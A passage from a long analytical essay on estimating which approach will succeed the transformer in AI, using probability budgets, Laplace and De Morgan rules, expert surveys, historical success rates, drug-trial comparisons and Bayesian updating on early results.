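Suppose the question is which approach most leading AI systems will use in the early 2040s. The records of past landmarks used earlier imply an even chance of another within about 16 to 18 years, so the current approach might get 50 percent. If ideas that nobody has named yet get 20 percent, 30 percent is left for known candidates. If there are 30 candidates, they average 1 percent each. Someone who thinks every serious candidate deserves at least 5 percent would need 150 percent for the candidates alone. The available 30 percent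 would cover only six candidates at 5 percent each, leaving nothing for the other 24.

Individual candidates can be well above or below the average. If three have unusually good evidence and get 5 percent each, the other 27 share 15 percent, or about 0.6 percent each. The average also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the list. Splitting the state space model entry into four versions makes 33 entries, and equal shares then raise that family's total from 1 percent to 3.6 percent without any new evidence.

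When somebody proposes a 31st approach, its probability should normally come out of the 20 percent reserved for unnamed ideas. The relative odds of the other 30 can then stay the same, a condition that decision theorists call "reverse Bayesianism". A forecaster who had reserved nothing would have to lower the probability of the existing candidates, or of the current approach, every time someone had a new idea.

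The probabilities must add up to no more than 100 percent only if the outcomes exclude each other. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up, new paradigms, large groups of AI agents, and AI that improves itself. Several of these could happen at once, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100 percent. Similarly, many approaches could work at large scale, even if only one becomes the standard.

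### Many small chances

Suppose 50 approaches each have a 1 percent chance of working at large scale, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39 percent

This is less than the 50 percent sum of the individual chances, because two or more approaches sometimes succeed together. It is still substantial, even if every approach on the list is very unlikely to succeed.

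But approaches often fail for the same reasons, such as the cautious builders and transformer-friendly chips that Rush described. Suppose that no alternative can work at scale unless some shared condition holds, such as suitable hardware becoming available. The table keeps each approach's overall chance at 1 percent and varies how much of it depends on the shared condition:

| Chance that the condition holds | Each approach's chance if it does | Chance that at least one of 50 works |
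|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 39% |
| 50% | 2% | 32% |
| 20% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 20% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

Being unsure of the 1 percent figure has the same effect as a shared condition. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that every approach has a 5 percent probability of success, and an 80 percent chance that every approach has a probability of practically zero. The third row describes this case. If one approach succeeds, the forecaster should raise the estimate for each of the others from 1 percent to 5 percent.

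Correlation has the opposite effect when several requirements must all be met. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies probabilities for a series of requirements, including cheap computation and a huge expansion of chip production. A reader objected that these two are correlated, so the chance of getting both is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. The reply was that they are indeed massively correlated, but that the forecast already took this into account. Multiplying is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier requirements have been met, as in the chain at the start from "it works" to AGI.

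### Ideas nobody has named

The 20 percent for unnamed ideas is the hardest part of the budget to justify. Under Cromwell's rule, a forecaster shouldn't give a possibility zero probability, but they can't give any probability to a specific idea they have never thought of. They can only reserve some for "something else". In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1992) compares this problem to recording the species found in a new region. An explorer may expect crows and be completely surprised by a giant panda.

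Laplace had a version of his rule for more than two kinds of outcome. If there are t possible kinds, and kind j has appeared n_j times in N observations, it gives kind j a probability of (n_j + 1)/(N + t) on the next observation. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan added one more category for kinds not yet seen:

P(kind j next) = (n_j + 1)/(N + t + 1)

P(new kind next) = 1/(N + t + 1)

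De Morgan gave no clear justification for this, but Zabell shows that drawing balls from an urn produces the same probabilities. The urn starts with one ball of each of the t known colours and one black ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour or, if it was black, with one of a new colour. Since there is only ever one black ball, new colours become rarer as the urn fills.

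The black ball can also have a different weight from the others, written θ. If no kinds are known in advance, the probabilities after n observations are

P(new kind next) = θ/(θ + n)

P(a kind seen n_j times next) = n_j/(θ + n)

With θ = 1, this is De Morgan's rule for t = 0. The population geneticist Warren Ewens published the formula behind it in 1972. Zabell's defence of the rule relies on later work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. People cannot spread probability equally over an infinite list of kinds, or over kinds they have never imagined, but they can have beliefs about how observations will group together. For example, before seeing three animals, an explorer can say how likely they are to be of three different kinds, whatever those kinds turn out to be. If the order of the observations does not matter, a natural choice of prior over these groupings leads to the formula above.

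The timeline by Baciak and colleagues divides AI since 1943 into five eras. If each era's dominant approach counts as a separate kind, the record has five observations and five kinds, and De Morgan's rule gives a 1/6 (17 percent) chance that the next dominant approach will also be a new kind. This is far too low for a field where every dominant approach so far has been new. For the five eras in turn, the rule would have given a new kind probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which multiply to a 1 in 120 chance that all five would be new.

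A larger θ fits the record better:

| θ | Chance that five observations are all different | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 5 | 21% | 50% |
| 10 | 42% | 67% |
| 50 | 82% | 91% |

The fit keeps improving however large θ gets, so five different kinds in a row cannot tell the forecaster where to stop.

The choice of categories makes this worse. Someone could instead sort the eras into neural networks and hand-written rules, which gives roughly the sequence neural, rules, neural, neural, neural. That sequence has only two kinds in five observations, but De Morgan's rule still gives a 17 percent chance of a new one, because for a fixed θ the chance doesn't depend on how many kinds have appeared. De Morgan himself let t increase whenever a new kind appeared. On that version, the chance of a new kind after five observations is 1/8 if two kinds have appeared and 1/11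 if five have, so a more varied record lowers the chance of a new kind.

The rule fails on the narrower categories because an era, unlike a draw from an urn, can't repeat the one before it. A new era begins only when the dominant approach changes, so the next one can't be the transformer again, although the rule gives that a 1/6 chance. The philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed a similar model in 1973 in which the rate of new kinds does not fall to zero, which suits AI better. A simple version applies Laplace's original rule to whether each era brought something new. The first era had to, so only the four later eras count as trials. All four brought something new, which gives a 5/6 chance, or 83 percent, that the next dominant approach will be new. With the two broad categories, only one of the four did, which gives 33 percent.

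Neither figure is the share of the budget for unnamed ideas, because an approach that has never been dominant can still be well known. State space models, for example, have never been dominant but are already on the list of candidates. The forecaster needs to know how often anyone had listed the eventual winner beforehand. Networks trained by backpropagation (1986) and deep learning (2012) had recognizable predecessors sixteen years before they became dominant, but symbolic programs (1956) and the transformer (2017) did not. Two out of four gives one half by Laplace's rule, so unnamed ideas should get about 25 of the 50 percent available to new approaches. That leaves an average of 0.8 percent for each of the 30 named candidates. Four cases are too few to distinguish 25 percent from the original 20 percent. The unnamed share should be much smaller for a forecast about 2028, since an approach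 that becomes dominant that soon has almost certainly been published already.

### What surveys say about the current approach

The most widely quoted evidence on how much probability to give current approaches is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported in March 2025. It found that 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented the report as showing that hundreds of researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way.

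The 76 percent is the proportion of people who thought success was improbable, and we can infer little from it about how improbable they thought it was. The survey result would be the same if they had a probability of 10 percent in mind and the rest had 60, which averages to 22 percent, or if they had 40 percent in mind and the rest had 70, which averages to 47.

Another limitation is that the survey's 475 participants chose which topics to answer. Only 31 percent answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, and 36 percent answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered on AGI, the 76 percent represents about 120 people. Academics made up 67 percent of the sample, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. They may know the unsolved problems best, but fewer of them work on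 the largest models.

The wording of survey questions matters even more. A respondent could expect AGI to come from an LLM with a new form of memory, and reasonably answer that scaling alone was unlikely to be enough. In the probability budget, that outcome might count under the current approach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framing of a question can move survey estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Changing the definition can move them much further. In one survey, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116.

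The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) directly asks AI experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records for probabilities. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely it was that most of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 80 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming the panelists did agree before 2100, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that they would do so by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

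The institute summarizes this as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but that median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and the even-odds date is in the late 2050s. The panel also answered a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's published highlights cover only the dates.

LEAP's estimate is compatible with the AAAI result. Someone could give AGI an 80 percent chance by 2100 and give scaling current approaches a 25 percent chance of producing it by then, which leaves 55 percent for everything else. That person would think that scaling will probably fail to produce AGI by then and that something else will probably succeed, but could still give each named alternative around 1 percent.

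The report on an earlier LEAP wave confused proportions of people with probabilities. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and the report presented the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. But a forecaster who was certain that 70 percent of the panel would choose "slow" would answer 70 even though they were certain that "slow" would win. Readers pointed this out, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

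### Personal estimates and founders' numbers

In a mid-2025 forum discussion, an AI safety researcher put the probability that "LLMs basically scaled to AGI" and "were the key paradigm" at "maybe like 65%", conditional on AGI arriving before 2035. The researcher counted full automation of AI research as AGI and included reinforcement learning that starts from an LLM in the paradigm. They had not thought the estimate through carefully, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

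The 65 percent estimate can be compatible with the AAAI result because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2035. If AGI arrives that soon, it probably comes from something that already works. Someone who accepts this estimate and gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving before 2035 would give LLMs a 0.3 × 0.65, or about 20 percent, chance of producing it by then. If they thought the possibility of LLMs succeeding later added little to that chance, they could answer "unlikely" to the AAAI question. All the alternatives together would have a 10.5 percent chance of producing AGI before 2035. If three fifths of that went to 30 named approaches, they would average about 0.2 percent each.

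In another discussion, a commenter estimated that if progress with current methods stalled, AGI would have around a 20 percent chance of arriving within the following decade. This was partly because a training run using as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime had become affordable, at roughly $200,000. If that whole 20 percent were divided among 30 named approaches, they would average only 0.7 percent each.

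People who have started companies to develop an alternative approach often know it best, but their timelines need more careful reading. A founder who announces AGI within five years may be setting a goal for the staff. A goal with a 5 percent chance of success can be worth pursuing, but stating those odds would make recruiting harder. The five-year timeline is a forecast only if the founder would also accept a bet on it.

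Even sincere estimates from founders are too high because of selection: the researchers most optimistic about their approaches are the most likely to found companies. Suppose 30 researchers each have an approach with a 1 percent chance of success, and each estimates that chance with a typical error of a factor of three in either direction. The most optimistic of the 30 will, on average, overestimate the chance about ninefold, putting it at around 9 percent.

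One way to check such numbers is to add them up. If four founders each give their own approach a 30 percent chance of replacing the transformer, the total is 120 percent, which leaves nothing for the transformer or any other approach. Asking each founder to estimate the chances of all the rival approaches too would quickly expose the problem.

The leaders of the largest AI companies have a better record than this suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that these leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months generally took between six and 18, while outside experts expected slower progress than occurred. But the leaders were forecasting an approach that their own companies were already scaling up, so they had a trend to extrapolate, and a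 founder with an untested design has no comparable trend.

Large investments do not show that an approach is likely to succeed either. Suppose investors pay $1 billion for a fifth of a company that would be worth $1 trillion if its approach succeeded. Their share would be worth $200 billion, so a 0.5 percent chance of success is enough for them to break even on average, even if failure leaves them with nothing. The billion-dollar sums raised by Sutskever, LeCun, Murati and Silver are therefore compatible with giving each of their approaches the 1 percent chance of success that the budget allows.

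## Success rates in the history of AI and other technologies

The 1 percent average comes only from dividing a fixed total among 30 candidates. The success rate of past approaches to AI provides a separate estimate. Nobody has kept a complete record of these approaches, so a forecaster has to choose which ones to include and what counts as success, and both choices have a large effect on the estimate.

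### Twenty approaches since 1956

The approaches in the table began between 1956 and 2021. Their supporters presented each one as either a route to general machine intelligence or an improvement on existing methods. Under the strict definition, an approach succeeded if it opened one of the eras in the timeline by Baciak and colleagues. Under the loose definition, it succeeded if many people have put it to practical use, alone or as part of a larger system.

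| Approach | Began | Promise | Outcome so far | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic programs | 1956 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Led AI for about three decades | Strict |
| Perceptron | 1957 | A machine that would walk, talk and see | Single-layer version stalled by 1969; its basic unit survives in today's networks | Loose |
| Fuzzy logic | 1965 | Reasoning with vague terms such as "warm" | Common in some appliances and industrial controls | Loose |
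| Expert systems | 1965 | Specialists' knowledge written as rules | Boom in the 1980s, then a crash; rule systems remain in use | Loose |
| Genetic algorithms | 1975 | Solutions that evolve by selection | Used for design and scheduling | Loose |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982 | Computers that reason, converse and translate | Built parallel logic machines that found few buyers | Neither |
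| Cyc | 1984 | Enough hand-written common sense for a machine to learn by reading | Millions of rules and a few customers | Neither |
| Bayesian networks | 1985 | Sound reasoning under uncertainty | Standard in diagnosis and risk analysis | Loose |
| Behaviour-based robotics | 1986 | Intelligence without a detailed internal model of the world | Household cleaning robots | Loose |
| Backpropagation networks | 1986 | Networks that learn their own features | Spread fast, lost ground in the 1990s, then returned | Strict |
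| Neuromorphic chips | 1989 | Brain-like computing on very little power | Research chips and a few niche products | Neither |
| Support vector machines | 1992 | Accurate classification with mathematical guarantees | A leading method until about 2012 | Loose |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 1997 | Networks that remember long sequences | Standard for speech and translation before the transformer | Loose |
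| Hierarchical temporal memory | 2005 | A copy of the neocortex's way of learning | Little use outside the company behind it | Neither |
| Brain simulation | 2005 | A simulated human brain within about a decade | Detailed models of small pieces of rodent brain | Neither |
| Deep learning | 2006 | Useful networks with many layers | Took over much of the field after 2012 | Strict |
| Neural Turing machines | 2014 | Networks that learn algorithms, using an external memory | Worked on small tasks; hard to train | Neither |
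| Capsule networks | 2017 | Recognizing objects from unfamiliar angles | Good on small images; did not scale well | Neither |
| Transformer | 2017 | Better translation and faster training | Basis of most current LLMs | Strict |
| State space models | 2021 | Long sequences at a lower cost than attention | Layers in hybrid models | Loose |

Four of the 20 approaches meet the strict definition of success, and 13, including those four, meet the loose one. Laplace's rule therefore gives the next approach a 5/22, or 23 percent, chance of strict success and a 14/22, or 64 percent, chance of loose success. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the success rate after s successes in n cases is a beta distribution with a = s + 1 and b = n − s + 1. The 90 percent interval, with 5 percent of the probability excluded at each end, is 10 to 38 percent for strict success and 46 to 79 percent for loose success.

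Some of the scores are debatable. Expert systems dominated commercial AI in the 1980s, and counting them as a strict success would raise the success rate from 23 to 27 percent. Cyc might count as a loose success because it had paying customers. But the nine partial successes matter far more, because counting them as successes raises the rate from 23 to 64 percent.

State space models are a typical partial success. IBM's *Hybrid thinking* describes Granite 4.0, a family of models with mostly state space layers and an occasional transformer layer, and reports memory savings of up to 70 percent. IBM kept the transformer layers because pure state space models had been weaker at some tasks, such as learning from a few examples. State space research therefore met the goal of making models cheaper, but not the goal of replacing attention.

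### Failures missing from the list

The intervals would be trustworthy if somebody had drawn the 20 approaches at random from everything researchers have tried. In fact the list contains every strict success in the period, because the definition picks them out, but only those failures that people still remember. This survivorship bias is easy to correct if the forecaster can guess how much is missing:

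true odds = odds on the list × (share of failures listed ÷ share of successes listed)

The odds of strict success on the list are 4 to 16. If the list includes every success but only one in five failures, the true odds are 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5 percent. If it includes only one in twenty failures, the true odds are 1 to 80, a probability of 1.2 percent.

Work on alternatives to standard attention suggests that the table leaves out a large share of approaches. Between 2018 and mid-2023, researchers published at least 80 papers on ways to avoid attention's quadratic cost, including adding a running memory, letting each token attend to only a few others (sparse attention), and using linear attention. By mid-2023, none had displaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. The table includes only one approach from this literature, state space models, because they later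 did better than most.

If each of those papers counts as a separate attempt, Laplace's rule gives the next one at most a 1/82, or 1.2 percent, chance of displacing attention. But many of the papers describe variations on the same few ideas. If they are grouped into four families (running memories, sparse attention, linear attention and state space models), the rule gives 1/6, or 17 percent. The lower figure is more appropriate for one particular design, and the higher one for a broad family.

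Some of these methods have recovered since 2023, and descendants of linear attention now make up most of the layers in hybrids such as Kimi K3 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model. The strict score is still zero because these hybrids keep some ordinary attention, but the loose score is no longer close to zero. Adoption can also reverse, so a method's record can depend on the year in which someone checks it. According to Tan and colleagues, the Chinese company MiniMax moved from a linear-attention hybrid back to full attention, and then to a mixture of full and sparse attention.

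### Approaches that looked dead

The same is true of neural networks on a much longer timescale. In 1975, six years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of single-layer perceptrons, almost anyone would have scored neural networks as a failure. Many researchers would have done the same in 2000, because support vector machines matched or beat neural networks on many tasks and had better theory. By 2012 neural networks had succeeded, so both verdicts would have been wrong.

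Rodney Brooks, who developed behaviour-based robotics, uses this history in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* to argue that new research ideas develop slowly. He estimates that most take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Neural networks took far longer. Researchers published the first computational models of neurons in 1943 and settled on a dominant type around 1960, but networks became the dominant method for labelling images only in 2012. Brooks's estimate is an impression based on experience, not a count, but it fits the table reasonably well.

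The table makes neural networks seem to have succeeded faster than they did, because it lists perceptrons, backpropagation and deep learning in separate rows with separate start dates. Merging all eight neural-network rows into one leaves 13 families with 2 strict successes, which lowers the estimate only slightly, from 23 to 20 percent. Neural networks, one of the two successes, then took 29 years to succeed if their success is dated to backpropagation, or 55 years if it is dated to deep learning. A forecaster in 2000 who counted neural networks as a failure would have had 1 success among the 11 families that existed by then, and an estimate of 15 percent.

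Bayes' rule shows how much hope to keep for an approach that has not succeeded yet. Suppose that 23 percent of approaches eventually succeed and that half of those need more than 20 years. For an approach that has gone 20 years without success,

P(succeeds eventually) = (0.23 × 0.5)/(0.23 × 0.5 + 0.77) = 13 percent

If all 16 strict failures in the table still had this chance, about two of them would eventually succeed, raising the number of successes from 4 to 6. This correction is much smaller than the one for forgotten failures, which could easily divide the success rate by five.

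People can also excuse any failure indefinitely by saying that the approach has not succeeded yet. The best way to prevent this is to score every approach at the same age. Sixteen of the 20 approaches began by 2006, and three of those met the strict definition of success within 20 years of their start. Laplace's rule then gives a 4/18, or 22 percent, chance of strict success within 20 years. Capsule networks, which are nine years old, no longer count as a failure. The estimate also excludes the transformer, because a fair count has to drop young successes along with young failures.

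### How ideas appear, die and replace each other

Studies of millions of papers avoid relying on one person's memory of which approaches mattered. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. An idea is "stable" in a year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is born when it first becomes stable, dies after three years without being stable, and can come back to life.

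The share of new ideas rose after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017, and fell back each time. Attention within computer science also became more concentrated. Lu and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. Over half of the recorded moves between subfields ended in AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would have come from. They found a similar rise and fall in structural biology.

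The concentration seems real, since it appears in both keywords and citations. The claim that each cycle declines more sharply than the last is much weaker. Lu and colleagues measured the decline by fitting a curve with six adjustable parameters to the number of active ideas in each cycle separately. The cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values, so such a curve could fit almost any data. Nouns are also a rough stand-in for ideas. "Attention" was a common word in computer science long before 2017, so its new meaning would not count as the birth of a new idea, although the results were similar when the researchers used phrases instead. Also, a researcher who moves from databases into AI may work on an alternative to the transformer.

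This matters for forecasts based on the amount of research effort, though it doesn't give a success rate for new approaches. If most new researchers work on variations of the same design, a tenfold increase in papers means much less than a tenfold increase in independent attempts at a new paradigm.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, come closer to measuring what a forecaster needs, which is how often new work replaces old. They studied 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024, using a disruption index that looks at what later authors cite:

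D = (cite only the new paper − cite it along with its references)/(all who cite the new paper or its references)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it together with works it built on, and 20 cite only those older works, then D = (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. The transformer paper, which displaced the LSTM, scores 0.46.

The number of highly disruptive papers (D above 0.3) published each year stayed roughly constant from 1965 to 2020, while the total number of papers grew enormously. Any one paper has therefore become less likely to be highly disruptive. The steady yearly number supports basing forecasts of new paradigms on calendar years rather than on the number of papers or researchers. This support is limited because reference lists have grown longer, which can lower D without any change in the research.

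Li and colleagues also found that papers combining unusual sources tend to be less disruptive. In 2,461 cases where the same work appeared in two versions, adding more unusual references was associated with a lower disruption score. Highly disruptive papers usually stayed close to the topic of the work they displaced. This is some reason to think the transformer's successor will do the same job as attention, but better, and won't come from an unusual mix of fields. However, the detailed case studies are all of famous breakthroughs, so they show that breakthroughs displace older work but not how many attempts at displacement failed.

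### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI has had few paradigms, so some forecasters look at technology as a whole. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends, such as bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, for sudden jumps. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one jump of a century or more that stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

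The researchers had looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, and they describe the result as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids this problem by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled for other reasons. The author judged that 12 of the 50 (24 percent) had a big jump, and guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 of 50 (8 percent). Someone involved in the AI Impacts work replied that their team had already examined eight of the technologies and confirmed jumps in three. That is close to the author's guess, though eight cases are too few to confirm it. The estimate fell from 32 to 8 percent mainly because the cases were chosen differently.

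A jump in performance is also different from a change of paradigm. AlexNet changed how most of the field worked, but on AI Impacts' measure it didn't advance image-recognition accuracy by even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, although the earlier trend covered only two years. Chess programs' ratings had no such jump between 1984 and 2018 either. The 8 percent is therefore useful for predicting a sudden leap in what AI can do, but of little use for predicting whether a new method will take over.

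### Drugs in clinical trials

Drug development has much better records, because companies need permission before they test a new drug on people, and a regulator later decides whether to approve it. About 10 percent of the drugs that enter Phase I, the first stage of human trials, are eventually approved, according to the review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. *Need for NAMs* gathered failure rates from 25 publications covering 60 partly overlapping periods between 1963 and 2017, with samples of up to 21,143 drugs.

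Unfinished cases make success rates hard to estimate even in drug development. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* followed 261 drugs that began their first human trials in the United States between 2007 and 2017. Regulators had approved 27 and companies had withdrawn 7, while the other 227 were still in development or had an unknown status. The success rate is 10 percent if those 227 count as failures and 79 percent if they are excluded. The true rate is probably much closer to 10 percent, since many companies drop a drug without announcing it.

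One way to use unfinished cases is to calculate the share of drugs that pass each stage and multiply the shares. If 50 percent pass Phase I, 30 percent Phase II and 60 percent Phase III, and regulators approve 90 percent of those that remain, the overall chance is 8 percent. A drug now in Phase III still supplies evidence about the first two stages. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* describes a study that used 12,728 steps between stages in 9,704 drug programmes. However, the method combines early-stage results from recent drugs with late-stage results from older ones. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, regard stage-by-stage estimates as biased and instead compare the number of drugs that enter Phase I with the number approved.

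Success rates also vary widely by type of drug. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives a 19.1 percent chance of approval for drugs for blood disorders, 4.7 percent for cancer drugs and 4.5 percent for respiratory drugs. It attributes part of the fall in the overall rate to the growing share of cancer drugs. More recently, Roland (2026) reported in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that industry-wide success rates were holding steady. If every drug other than cancer drugs had a 10 percent chance, raising the share of cancer drugs from 30 to 50 percent would lower the average from 8.4 to 7.4 percent, even though no type of drug had become harder to develop. The success rate of AI approaches could fall in the same way if cheap experiments let researchers test many more approaches that are unlikely to work.

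Forecasters of AI can borrow the method of counting every attempt from a fixed starting point, and they should expect most promising candidates to fail. But the 10 percent approval rate for drugs does not apply to AI. Many drugs can succeed at once (79 new active substances reached patients in 2025), so approval resembles the loose definition of success, whereas only one AI approach at a time can be the standard. Drugs entering Phase I have already survived years of laboratory tests, while some AI approaches in the table started as little more than an idea. A failed neural network can also improve when computers become faster, unlike a failed molecule.

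### Choosing between reference classes

Even for a drug, the right rate is not obvious. A cancer drug that has its first human trial in Japan belongs to three classes with different approval rates. The rate is about 10 percent for drugs in general and 4.7 percent for cancer drugs. Of the 22 cancer drugs in the same cross-sectional study that companies first tested in Japan, regulators approved 6, or 27 percent.

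The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and it became known as the reference class problem. A common answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrower classes have fewer cases. The 90 percent interval for the Japanese trials runs from 15 to 45 percent. Companies may also have chosen Japan for drugs that already looked good.

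Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the reference class problem, because people still have to decide which facts to base the belief on. For example, the probability that a drug will be approved given that it is a cancer drug differs from the probability given that it is a cancer drug first tested in Japan. On this view, a forecaster who states a probability should also state what it is conditional on.

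The same problem is worse for AI approaches. In 2021, state space models could be classed as a new neural-network approach. Two of the five such approaches in the table that began after 2000 met the strict definition, so Laplace's rule gives 3/7, or 43 percent, with an interval from 15 to 73 percent. State space models could also be classed as a proposal to avoid the computation that attention requires, and about 1 percent of such proposals have succeeded. Both classes are narrow and seem natural.

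Despite this, using some reference class is usually better than using none. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued this in 1993, using the example of a team Kahneman had joined to write a school curriculum. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that none had finished in less than seven years, but had not thought of this when making an estimate minutes earlier. The work took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo called a forecast based on the details of a plan the inside view and one based on the record of similar cases the outside view.

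AI has no obvious set of similar cases, unlike the curriculum team's project. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are largely disputes about how to read the history of technology. Someone who sees a long acceleration, with each technology building on the last, expects the next breakthrough soon, while someone who sees a series of broken promises expects another broken promise. Each can call their forecast an outside view. Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge alone doesn't settle this, but some reference classes are still better than others. A list that other people compiled for another purpose, such as the Wikipedia list, is harder to skew towards the answer a forecaster prefers. When no such list exists, forecasters can write down the classes and their weights before they calculate any rates.

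Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a named approach will become the field's standard within 20 years of its start. They give a weight of 20 percent to the table's figure at a fixed age (22 percent). They give 50 percent to the same figure after assuming that only one failure in five made the list (4.4 percent), and 30 percent to the papers on alternatives to attention (1.2 percent). The weighted average is

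0.2 × 22% + 0.5 × 4.4% + 0.3 × 1.2% = 7 percent

They should report this together with the range from 1 to 22 percent, because the average alone hides how far the classes disagree.

The probability budget provides a further check. If each of 30 candidates has a 7 percent chance, about two of them should take over in 20 years. Starting every candidate at the table's 22 percent would mean expecting six or seven. AI has had four takeovers in seventy years, or one about every 18.5 years, and in roughly half of these cases nobody had listed the winner beforehand. Named candidates should therefore account for about half a takeover in 20 years, which gives each a 1.8 percent chance. Giving the uncorrected table no weight lowers the forecaster's average to 3.2 percent, much closer to that figure.

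## How early results should change the estimate

The corrected base rates above support a starting estimate of about 2 percent that a named approach will become the field's standard. That estimate uses no information specific to the approach, which early test results can provide. By Bayes' rule, these results should change the estimate according to how much more often they occur for approaches that become the standard than for those that don't.

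Suppose 90 percent of eventual winners and 30 percent of eventual losers beat a transformer in a small-scale test. If a new design does so, the likelihood ratio is 3, and its odds of success go from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of 5.8 percent. Suppose an outside group then trains a large model with the design and finds the same advantage. If this happens to 60 percent of the winners that had a small-scale win and 12 percent of the losers that had one, the ratio is 5, and the odds become 30:98, or 23 percent.

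Technical results alone cannot raise the estimate much further. In the invented chain from "it works" to AGI, only a quarter of the approaches that worked at large scale displaced the current one. A forecaster who accepts that figure should stop at 25 percent even after conclusive proof that the design works at scale, because displacing the current approach also depends on things like cost, chips and how cautious the people who build large models are.

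### Several results from one team

Inventors usually report several wins at once. We can multiply the ratios for these wins only if the results are independent once we know whether the approach is a winner or a loser. Results from one team rarely are, because the tests tend to share code, data and a badly tuned transformer as the comparison. Multiplying the ratios anyway can greatly overstate the chance of success. Five wins with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 243 and raise the estimate from 2 percent to 83 percent.

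Suppose that a flaw of this kind makes 20 percent of eventual losers win every test their team runs. The other 80 percent have a 12.5 percent chance of winning each test, so the chance that a loser wins any one test is still 30 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of eventual winners win all their tests and the rest win none.

| Wins reported by one team | Estimate if the wins were independent | Estimate with the shared flaw |
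|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 16% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 36% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 8.4% |

No number of further tests by the team can raise the ratio above 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, because those tests cannot rule out the flaw. Outsiders can rule it out with a single test that uses their own code.

Even the first win may not justify raising the estimate. One of the earlier base rates, 1.2 percent, came from published papers on alternatives to standard attention, and inventors nearly always report some advantage when they propose an alternative. That base rate already includes this first win, so raising the estimate for it would count it twice.

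### Re-tests of transformer modifications

Studies in which one group re-tests many claims under the same conditions give some idea of how large the ratios are. In an early example, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and compared them with a standard model of 223 million parameters. Of the 51 variants in their main results, 15 ended with a lower loss (prediction error on unseen text) than the standard model. Only ten beat it by more than about 0.01, and five of those ten were versions of one idea, a gated activation function, in which one part of a layer controls how much of another part gets through.

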